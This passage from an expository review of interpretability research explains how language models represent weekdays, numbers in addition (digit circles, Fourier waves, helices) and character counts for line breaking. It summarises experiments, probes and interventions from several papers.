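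The model does represent the time, but mostly outside the plane containing the days. The strongest component of variation in these activations almost entirely reflected the hour, and it was nearly perpendicular to that plane, at 88 degrees.

They also tested whether the small shift around the ring affects what the model does. In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they steered the weekday up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then steered by the same distance along the difference between late and early times, with the part along the ring removed, and the prediction moved 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is the clearest result against a continuous clock, because the model's prediction does respond to time information at that word, but that information doesn't come from the ring.

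A point between two days could also mean that the model is unsure which day is correct. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the days and how strongly the wording favoured each. As the wording became more balanced, activations moved towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. For days two apart, such as Monday and Wednesday, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. Once the sentence favoured the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke.

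For days two or three apart, the activations formed two separate groups. An average over both groups would have fallen between the days and falsely suggested continuity. For neighbouring days, the spokes were too close together to separate the groups clearly, so the test is least conclusive for the gaps where a continuous ring would matter most.

The last test used 16-token excerpts of ordinary web text, each ending with the name of a day. Activations for a single day had a typical spread of 0.65 ring radii, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the activations at first seemed to fill the gaps between days. To see why, Gupta and colleagues replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23, and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. The preceding text had mostly moved all seven days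 together, without turning the ring.

All of these excerpts ended with a day's name, so they could not show whether other words belong in the gaps between days. "Weekend", which Engels and colleagues found between Saturday and Sunday, might be one such word. But a weekend consists of both days, so the word's position could reflect its overlap with each of them rather than a moment between them.

### A ring of ordinary directions

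The clock-time experiments are close to Olah's "midnight on Tuesday" test for a true manifold, and their results favour ordinary directions arranged in a ring. Each day has its own direction, and distance along it reflects how strongly the sentence indicates that day, much as it would for a present-or-absent feature. The directions for neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.62, far more overlap than unrelated features usually have.

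Within the plane, the days don't add like ordinary features. If the model represented "Monday or Wednesday" by adding half of each direction, the result would point exactly along Tuesday, with 0.62 of its length. Gupta and colleagues found that sentences with "Monday or Wednesday" instead produced activations near Monday or near Wednesday. The average activations for the seven days can span up to six dimensions, so the model may represent the second day outside the plane.

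These models do arrange the days in a circle, and the interventions by Engels and colleagues show that two coordinates are enough to set which day a model starts from. But there is now less support for the idea that every point on the circle has a meaning, and therefore for treating weekdays as an irreducible feature. Weekdays may also be an unusually poor place to look for a continuous representation, since people rarely need to refer to anything between one day and the next. Gupta and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

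## Numbers in arithmetic: lines, digits and helices

Numbers are a harder test of curved representations than weekdays, because a model has to combine two values exactly to answer "27 + 38 =". In 2024 and 2025, researchers described four codes for numbers inside language models: a direction along which larger numbers lie farther, a circle for each decimal digit, a set of repeating waves, and a helix that joins a line to several circles. The first comes from a different task than the others, which overlap so heavily that they may describe one representation.

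### A direction that grows with magnitude

The simplest way to represent numbers would be along a line in activation space. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for such a line in Llama 2 and other models, using questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the activation vector at the end of the name for 1,000 well-known people or places. They then used partial least squares to find the directions in activation space that were most useful for predicting the model's own answer.

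In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, seven directions predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. R² was at least 0.79 for death years, populations, latitudes and longitudes, but only 0.43 for elevations. When the researchers shifted the activation along a single direction, the model's answer for Karl Popper's birth year changed from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968. Across many people, the size of the shift and the year in the answer had a rank correlation of 0.84.

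The control was coarse, however. Pushing along the population direction changed the answer for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to 1.3 billion. Pushes meant for one property also moved the answers for others, with an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the intended property. Part of each direction may therefore represent "larger" in general. These experiments also used facts about people and places, so the number never appeared in the question. They show how a model stores rough quantities rather than the exact ones that addition requires.

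### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers at once, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct sum was 833, the model was more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. If the model added numbers along a slightly noisy line, most of its errors would be near misses.

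They therefore trained a probe for each digit, which placed the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle. On new numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in most other bases rarely exceeded 20%, and a probe that placed the whole number on one circle was right less than 1% of the time.

To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit this way should change 375 to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A similar edit along a number line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles affect the output, but the model may also hold the number in another form, or have copied it elsewhere before the edit.

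### Waves of several periods

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) started from a model's answers instead of its inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They then converted the output of each part of each layer into scores for the possible answers, and used a Fourier transform to split those scores into waves.

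The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with a period of 2 raises the scores of all even numbers or all odd ones. Much longer waves raised the scores of every number near the answer.

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which contains the neurons. Zhou and colleagues removed either the short waves (periods up to about 10) or the long ones from each part and measured how many sums the model still got right.

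| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward parts | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit these separate roles. When the researchers removed long waves from the feed-forward parts, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. When they removed short waves from attention, answers were off by less than 6. Similar waves appeared in GPT-J and Phi-2, which the researchers had only prompted with a few examples.

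### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a line and waves in one formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answered with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. Apart from a constant, they modelled the activation vector at a number a as

h(a) = a·u + the sum over T of [cos(2πa/T)·vT + sin(2πa/T)·wT]

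where T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100, and u, vT and wT are vectors fitted to the activations. With a single period, this curve is an ordinary helix, like a spring. With four, it is a "generalized helix" in which four circles share one line.

To test how much of the relevant information this helix captures, they ran a sum with a different first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's value for a. They measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. In GPT-J, copying in the real activation for a raised the score by up to 8.34. The corresponding figures were 7.21 for the helix, 6.83 for the circles without the line, 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

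Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix without the numbers ending in 3, and those numbers fell roughly where expected, with 93 between 89 and 95. They took this as evidence of a true manifold in Olah's sense. The result shows that the arrangement is regular, but they tested only whole numbers, so it doesn't show whether the points in between mean anything. The line also fails Olah's scaling requirement, as does a year stored as a length.

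### Adding 27 and 38

On a circle with period 10, adding one turns the angle by 36 degrees. After removing full turns, 27 is at 252 degrees and 38 is at 288. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of the digit 5. On a circle with period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 38 is at 136.8. These add up to 234 degrees, the position of 65.

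The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it would have to add angles using identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α·cos β + cos α·sin β

On the period-10 circle, 27 has coordinates (−0.31, −0.95) and 38 has (0.31, −0.95). The identities give (−1, 0), the point at 180 degrees.

In GPT-J, attention copies both helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the multiplications that the identities require, so they have good evidence for the neurons' input and output but not for how the neurons combine the two helices.

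To convert the circles into an answer, a network could score each candidate c by how well its position matches the sum's position on each circle, which is cos(2π(65 − c)/T). With equal weight on all four circles, the scores are:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 64 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
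| 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The period-100 circle barely separates 65 from 64, but the circles with shorter periods separate them easily. Across all the circles, the numbers below 100 closest to 65 are 55 and 75, which match it on every circle except the period-100 one. This fits GPT-J's mistakes, since more than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether failures to carry could explain the answers that were 10 too low, and found no support for that explanation.

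Circles alone can't distinguish 65 from 165, because all four are back at their starting points after 100 steps and the sums go up to 198. The linear part can separate the two numbers even if it is imprecise, because 165 lies much further along the line than 65. A line alone would be a poor way to add. The best line through GPT-J's numbers had an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% of those right.

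The line raised the measured effect only from 6.83 to 7.21, but that test replaced numbers below 100, which already have different positions on the period-100 circle. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much the line helps with larger sums. Many of GPT-J's later neurons also had effects on the answer scores that repeated every 200, which would distinguish 65 from 165 without a line.

The same ambiguity may explain why Llama sometimes answered 114 instead of 14 when Feucht and colleagues copied a calendar sum into an addition problem. They suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds digit of a calendar sum, and without that digit, 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100.

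### Networks trained on modular addition

The idea of adding on circles came from small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around. As Kantamneni and Tegmark recount, Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that one-layer transformers could solve new modular sums when they learned to arrange the numbers in circles. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained the calculation as adding angles, and Zhong and colleagues named it the "Clock" algorithm.

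Zhong and colleagues also found another method, called "Pizza", in some networks. It produces waves for half the summed angle, then converts them into waves for the whole angle. Circular representations of numbers can therefore support more than one algorithm. Ordinary sums don't wrap around, but their last digits do, so circles can also help a language model with ordinary addition.

### Different codes or different probes?

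The circle for the units digit and the circle with period 10 are identical, since both depend only on the last digit. For the tens digit, a strict digit code would put 20 to 29 at a single point, 72 degrees, while the period-100 circle spreads them from 72 to 104.4 degrees. But if a probe rotates the period-100 circle back by 16.2 degrees, every number lies within 16.2 degrees of the position for its tens digit. These positions are 36 degrees apart, so without noise the probe would read every tens digit correctly. The high accuracy of digit probes therefore doesn't show which code the model uses. A better test would compare 29 with 30, which are 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle but 36 degrees apart in the digit code.

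The waves might also explain why so few digit edits worked exactly. For example, changing 375 to 370 turns an odd number into an even one. Levy and Geva moved the point on the units circle but did not adjust a separate period-2 wave, so the edited activation may have contained conflicting information about the last digit.

Researchers disagree more seriously about how neurons produce the answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each raise the scores of some answers. In Llama 3 8B, they matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules. One neuron, for example, responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems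 by less. The researchers think Fourier features describe this mechanism only partially.

The two descriptions partly overlap. A neuron that responds to even results follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to a range of results helps to estimate magnitude. The descriptions differ on whether the neurons calculate a sum jointly or each contribute a separate hint. Feucht and colleagues found that the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B work together. The 28 neurons behind its additions formed groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs within each group added up to a vector pointing to the sum's position on a circle with that period. Switching off just the two neurons for odd and even moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

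Llama's neurons also multiply two weighted sums, which could supply the products missing from Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J. On calendar questions, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one weighted sum responds to the starting item and the other to the gap. On ordinary additions, both sums respond to both numbers, so the multiplication is harder to interpret.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models divide addition by digit instead of by period. They identified separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In one case, while the model was solving 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773, and the answer became 573. In Llama 3 8B, such edits to additions produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

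These groups included about 60% of the neurons in each layer, so they are much less specific than the 28 that Feucht and colleagues found. Most of the tests also avoided carrying, where separate digits would have to interact. Carrying appears to cause some errors in longer sums. *Close enough?* (2026) cites Wen and colleagues, who attribute off-by-one errors to noise that pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary.

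### What tokenisation changes

Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B reads one digit at a time. Levy and Geva found digit circles in both, so a model can represent individual digits even when it reads a multi-digit number as one token.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked where the waves come from and began by showing that waves alone are weak evidence. Strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every language model they examined, in older word vectors, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. A wave can also be present without being usable. Suppose one coordinate equals the number itself, plus 3 if the number is odd. The coordinate alternates strongly between odd and even numbers, but the values for the two sets overlap, so no threshold can separate them.

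The same thing happened in networks that Fu and colleagues trained on identical text. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a stronger period-10 wave than a transformer, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from the LSTM better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on the transformer. This criticism weakens claims based only on a Fourier transform, but not those supported by experiments in which removing waves or copying in a helix changed the model's answers.

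Fu and colleagues then trained transformers only on addition. When numbers of up to nine digits are split into three-digit tokens, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000. In 512,734 + 301,498, for example, the last tokens add up to 1,232, so the model must output 232 and carry 1. A linear probe could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the codes these networks learned. When every number and sum fitted into one token, no sum had to be reduced modulo 1,000, and the probes stayed near chance.

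This agrees with an earlier result from Zhou and colleagues, who also used single-token numbers. A GPT-2 XL trained only on addition developed no short waves and reached 94.4% accuracy. A smaller GPT-2 reached only 54%, but got 100% when they gave it number vectors from a model already trained on text.

A model can therefore learn these codes from text even when each number is a single token. Fu and colleagues found that it learns them partly from the words around each number. When they swapped the numbers between passages, the transformer's score for reading the last digit fell from 85 to 29. The codes also depend on the number base. Training on addition in base 15 produced codes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15.

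### How much of the arithmetic this explains

For addition, copying in the helix had 86% of the effect of copying in GPT-J's real activation. The figure was 95% for subtracting 23, but only 66% for multiplying by 1.5 and 68% for solving x − a = 0. It was 83% for division by 5 without a remainder, where the polynomial did equally well. On these last three tasks, nine principal components beat the helix, so the activations must contain something useful that the helix lacks. The percentages measure how much of a score the helix restored on problems the model could already solve, not the share of problems it explains. The evidence that the sum is represented as a helix was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

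Later work found the waves in many more models. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues built a wave-based probe that read the values of number tokens almost perfectly from the input vectors of most Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. A follow-up, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), found that such probes also worked in the middle layers and on ordinary text, including passages about medicine or cooking.

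OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its input vectors did not follow the wave pattern, yet it made errors on only 0.05% of additions. Accurate addition therefore doesn't require waves in the input vectors, although later layers could still create waves.

Badly encoded inputs explain only some mistakes. Kadlčík and colleagues found that in six models, between 1% and 41% of addition errors involved a number that the probe decoded incorrectly, depending on the model. When they adjusted the vectors for four such numbers in Llama 3 1B to fit the wave pattern, the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The remaining errors must have other causes, such as mistakes in combining the numbers or in converting the sum to an answer.

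Steering experiments suggest that the known circles also don't fully explain how Llama represents the sum. Feucht and colleagues could change Llama's answer by moving the activation to another number's position on each circle, but they had to make the circles ten times their normal size. At normal size, the circles may not be enough to override whatever else later layers use.

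## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku: a quantity on a curve

The numbers in the arithmetic experiments appeared in the prompt, but language models also track quantities that aren't written in the text. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and to predict where such a line will end, a model must count the characters already in it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this. They found that the model stores the count along a curve and detects the end of a line by rotating this curve to match a second curve, which represents the line's width.

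### What the model has to work out

One prompt is a passage about choosing a chemical element, with lines of at most 50 characters. The last line has reached 42 characters and ends with the word "called". The word "tin" would fit, since it and the space before it bring the line to 46 characters. If the next word is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model should predict a newline first.

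A person can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only a sequence of token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the word it expects next.

The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

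### Ten features, one curve

A linear probe on an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this would mean a typical error of about five characters.

A linear probe can do equally well on a curve, so that result doesn't show that the model stores the count as a length along one direction. For example, on a helix with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, θ/10) that makes two full turns, the third coordinate is proportional to θ, so a linear probe for θ would reach an R² of 1. But that coordinate accounts for only 12% of the variance. The rest comes from the circular motion, which the probe doesn't use.

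Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. The curve looked like a helix in the first three components and had a more complicated twist in the next three.

The researchers first noticed the representation through a dictionary of 10 million features, trained with a method similar to a sparse autoencoder but covering several layers at once. Ten of these features responded to the character count, each over its own range. At the word "called", for example, the features for counts of about 35 to 55 and about 45 to 65 were both active. The ranges were wider at higher counts, much as people and animals distinguish large numbers less precisely than small ones.

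The ten features and the curve describe the same thing. Suppose two neighbouring features peak at counts of 45 and 55 and have perpendicular directions d1 and d2. As the count rises from 45 to 55, let an angle φ go from 0 to 90 degrees, and let the features' strengths be cos φ and sin φ. Their sum

cos φ·d1 + sin φ·d2

then moves along an arc from d1 to d2. At a count of 50, both strengths are 0.71, and the point is halfway along the arc. We can therefore read the count from the two strengths or from the position on the arc.

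Neighbouring features in Haiku are not perpendicular, but they combine in a similar way, with two or three active at a time. When the researchers rebuilt the 150 averages from the ten features alone, the rebuilt curve closely followed the original, with slight kinks near the features' directions. They interpret the distance from the origin as the model's confidence in its estimate. Scaling the vector would then leave the count unchanged, as Olah's definition of a manifold requires.

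A dictionary's entries can depend on its size, but dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve into similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the division is in some sense canonical. There was still some splitting, with three features covering counts of roughly 20 to 45, one at every line width, another mainly in wide lines and a third mainly near the end of a line. To avoid breaking a curve into separate entries, Goodfire has since proposed block-sparse featurizers, which look for subspaces instead of single directions.

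### Why a line or 150 directions would work badly

If the model stored the count as a length along one direction, with equal steps, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Smaller steps would shorten the vectors but make neighbouring counts harder to tell apart.

Shifting the line away from the origin doesn't solve the problem, because transformers rescale activation vectors to a standard length before each part of a layer. After rescaling, only the direction of a vector matters, and the points on a straight line cover less than 180 degrees. With 150 counts, neighboring vectors are at most 1.2 degrees apart on average, and the angles are very uneven. If the line is closest to the origin at count 75, and its distance there is ten times the spacing between counts, then going from 75 to 76 turns the vector by 5.7 degrees, but going from 149 to 150 turns it by only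 0.1. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep all its points at a similar distance from the origin and still separate them.

Representing counts along a straight line also makes them difficult to compare. Attention compares two vectors using a dot product, which for two numbers stored as lengths is their product. A count of 45 in a line of text 50 characters wide gives 2,250, and a count of 100 in a line 150 characters wide gives 15,000, although the second line is much further from its end. No threshold on the product could therefore detect that a line of text is nearly full.

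A separate perpendicular direction for each count would give a perfect linear readout, but it would take 150 dimensions for one quantity, and the model needs similar codes for line width, token length and the number of characters remaining. It would also handle small errors badly, and the model's estimate is typically off by several characters. The vector for 42 would be as far from the vector for 43 as from the one for 140. On a curve, a slightly wrong estimate is still close to the right point.

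### Where the ripples come from

The cosine similarity between the vectors for two counts is high for neighbouring counts, negative for counts further apart and positive again beyond that. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing", a term from signal processing for the oscillations that surround a sharp peak. It appears as ripples in the curve.

Ringing arises when a code that needs many dimensions has to fit into a few. For simplicity, we can join the 150 counts into a loop so that there are no ends. We'll assume that the ideal similarity falls evenly from 1 for identical counts to 0 for counts ten or more apart. With 150 dimensions, we can choose vectors that have exactly these similarities.

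To find the best approximation in five dimensions, write the similarities in a 150-by-150 table. Each entry depends only on how far apart the two counts are, as with the scores for months, so the eigenvectors are again waves. The five with the largest eigenvalues are the constant, the cosine and sine that go once around the loop, and the cosine and sine that go twice around. Their eigenvalues are about 10 for the constant, 9.9 for each of the once-around waves and 9.4 for each of the twice-around ones. If we keep only these five, the similarity between two counts k apart becomes

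[10 + 2 × 9.9·cos(2πk/150) + 2 × 9.4·cos(4πk/150)] / 48.6

| Distance between counts | Ideal similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 44 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.19 |

The central peak is now much wider, and the similarity oscillates beyond it, because the faster waves that would sharpen the peak and cancel the slow waves farther out are missing. The once-around waves form a circle, and the twice-around waves make it rise and fall twice, like the seam of a baseball. Each step along this curve turns the vector by about 3.4 degrees, nearly three times the largest average turn possible along a straight line.

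If we treat each count as a feature, the nonzero values away from the peak are interference between features for different values of the same quantity. When the model represents a count of 42, a readout for 86 gives −0.24 and a readout for 117 gives 0.19, though both should give 0. Gurnee and colleagues think unrelated features are less likely to share these dimensions, because the count is active on so many tokens.

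Haiku's curve fits this account fairly well. Waves like these explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much variance as possible. The fit was this close even though the waves don't allow for the widening ranges. The ringing grew stronger as the representation became sharper from layer to layer, as the derivation predicts. Ringing also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest.

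Gurnee and colleagues call the ripples optimal, but only in the sense that they best preserve a chosen pattern of similarity. The derivation doesn't show that training optimizes for that pattern. Ripples are also weak evidence about what a model does with a curve, since any sharply peaked pattern of similarity produces them when there are too few dimensions. For example, Karkada and colleagues' circle of months has ripples even though it comes from word vectors, which don't compute anything.

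### Curve detectors in a vision model

Researchers had already found a continuous quantity divided among discrete units in the image classifier InceptionV1. About ten of its neurons detect curved edges, each responding most strongly to one orientation. An orientation returns to its starting point after a full turn, so it fits the loop in the derivation better than a character count does. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the orientations the neurons covered.

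Two neurons could hold the sine and cosine of an angle, so it isn't obvious why a network would use ten. In Anthropic's bulletin for May 2023, Chris Olah and Josh Batson studied this with a version of the 2022 toy network. They arranged many features around a circle and activated those close to a randomly chosen angle, then varied how close a feature had to be to activate. They suggested that networks might spontaneously divide a continuous range into discrete units, but called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that some of the divisions arose because training had failed to find the best solution.

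According to Gurnee and colleagues, Olah also predicted that such a curve would have ripples, and Gorton later observed them in InceptionV1's curve detectors. That ripples appear in both an image classifier and a language model suggests that they come from fitting a finely divided quantity into limited space, not from anything particular to text. However, the original curve detectors in InceptionV1 are the network's own neurons, while the ten ranges in Haiku come from a dictionary. Dictionaries of different sizes gave similar results, which makes the ranges more credible but doesn't show that Haiku itself treats the count as ten separate units.

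### From token lengths to a line break

Haiku computes the count mostly in the attention parts of its layers, each of which contains several heads. A head computes a vector called a query from the current token and another called a key from each earlier token. It attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.

The model begins with token lengths, which its input vectors already encode. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer attends only to the last newline, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens instead. Once it no longer attends to the newline, its output favours a count of about 40, which is roughly eight tokens of five characters each. The head lowers this estimate if the tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

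Other heads make the same change at different points in the line of text. Each head in the first layer moves the activation almost along a straight line, but the heads act at different points and in different directions, so the sum of their outputs traces a curve. The five most important heads in the first layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97.

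The model stores the width of the preceding line at the newline token, on a second curve. The vectors for a character count and an equal line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before an attention head acts on them. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose weights align the two sets of vectors, raising the largest similarity to nearly 1 and pairing each count with a slightly greater width. Such a head attends strongly to the newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment.

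The waves make this possible. In the five-dimensional example, one step along the curve rotates a point by 2.4 degrees in the plane it circles once and by 4.8 degrees in the plane it circles twice. To match each count with a width five characters greater, a head can rotate by 12 degrees in the first plane and 24 in the second. One fixed set of weights can perform these rotations, which slide the whole curve along itself. Most curves with many bends, including those from the simulation with attracting and repelling points, can't be slid along themselves by a rotation.

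A single boundary head can give similar outputs at different distances from the line's end. A response that peaks when 11 characters remain, for example, could be equally strong at 5 and at 17, and one head in Haiku does give similar outputs at those two distances. The model therefore uses several heads with different offsets, usually about three in a layer. One head's output changes most when between 10 and 20 characters remain, and another's when between 5 and 15 remain. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but together the outputs trace a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances.

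The last step is to compare the space remaining with the length of the next word. Late in the network, the model represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, along curves that are much straighter than the one for the character count. Suppose r characters remain, the next word needs w characters, and the activation vector contains r·a + w·b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. A linear readout can then compute r − w, which is negative exactly when the word doesn't fit. If both quantities lay along the same direction, a readout could recover only r + w, so five characters remaining with a three-character word would give the same vector as three remaining with a five-character word.

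Gurnee and colleagues derived a dividing plane from average activations and tested it on real text. It predicted whether the next token should be a newline with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen newline position scored higher than a randomly chosen non-newline position 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model predicting a different next word, and others from reducing its decision to three dimensions. The model doesn't seem to have a general rule that shifts probability to the newline from every word too long to fit on the line. When the researchers removed the line breaks from a prompt, the probabilities of possible next words changed in a way that such a rule wouldn't explain.

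### Interventions and "visual illusions"

To test whether the model uses the curve's subspace, the researchers zeroed it out in one early layer. This greatly increased the loss when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. Removing the two-dimensional subspace that represents the number of characters remaining had the same selective effect.

They then changed the count in the aluminum prompt. If μ42 is the average activation for the true count of 42 and μc is the average for another count c, the replacement was

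new activation = old activation − μ42 + μc

They made this change in three early layers, at the last word and at the word before it, where they used a count six lower. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to control whether the model predicted a newline. In a similar experiment, they controlled the newline by changing the number of characters remaining.

These interventions show that the subspaces carry the count and the space remaining, but a different code in the same dimensions could have produced the same results. The alignment in the boundary heads is better evidence that the model uses the shape of the curve, because it shows how the weights match one set of positions to another.

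The researchers found another way to test the counting heads by looking at other kinds of text. In git diffs, a common format for recording changes to code, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks a new block. The researchers predicted that "@@" would disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted a line break. Inserting "@@" also changed the model's answer when they asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. They compare these effects to visual illusions in which arrowheads change the apparent length of a line.

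The researchers also inserted 180 other two-character strings. The original probability of a newline was 0.79, and most strings lowered it only moderately. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols or separators, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower it more. The successful prediction is good evidence that these heads matter, but the correlation is harder to interpret because code symbols may also lower the probability by making the passage look less like prose with a fixed width.

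### Other models and other counts

Gurnee and colleagues studied only one model and one task. They did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles long words made of more than one token.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of up to 0.86. The averages again formed a helix, and three principal components accounted for 96.8% of the variance among them. Removing those three dimensions greatly increased the model's line-breaking error, while removing three random ones had little effect.

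They then fine-tuned one copy of the model to predict newlines in the usual way, and another only to make its internal activations match an ideal helix, with no training on its output.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Match to the ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained to predict newlines | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained to match the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

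Training the helix did improve line breaking. But when Todd and colleagues copied just the helix part of the activations from either trained version into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. The version with the lowest error also had a helix hardly better than the original's. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from other changes made during training. Llama needs the count to break lines, but an inaccurate helix doesn't seem to be the main cause of its mistakes.

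Aligned curves also appear in a different task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in one layer tracked how close the sentence was to its target length. They responded over different, overlapping ranges, much like Haiku's boundary heads.

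The same heads were active when the target length was only implied, as in a prompt with several random strings of equal length. The model stored each string's length at its closing mark. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at those marks with ones from shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would end sooner. In the heads' queries and keys, current position and target length lay on two curves, aligned so that each position best matched the length equal to it. The replacement experiment tested only where the model stores the length, not this alignment, which was observed.

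Not every ordered quantity has such a curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth and table columns, one principal component accounted for over 90% of the variance among the averages. Indentation needed two or three components. The size of numbers needed four or five, and the averages had no clear order, although a probe could partly predict a number's size.

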